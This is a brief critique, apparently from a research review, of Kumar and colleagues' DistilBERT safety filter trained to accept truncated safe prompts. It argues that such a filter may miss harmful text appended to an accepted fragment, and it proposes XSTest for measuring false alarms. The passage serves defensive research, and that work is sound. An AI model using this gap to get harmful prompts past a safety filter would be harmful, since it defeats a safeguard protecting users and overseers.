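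Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe. This reduces false alarms, but a filter that accepts a fragment no longer protects against additions to it. Their safe test prompts, which they generated with ChatGPT, may rarely begin like harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, would be a harder test of how false alarms grow with d.
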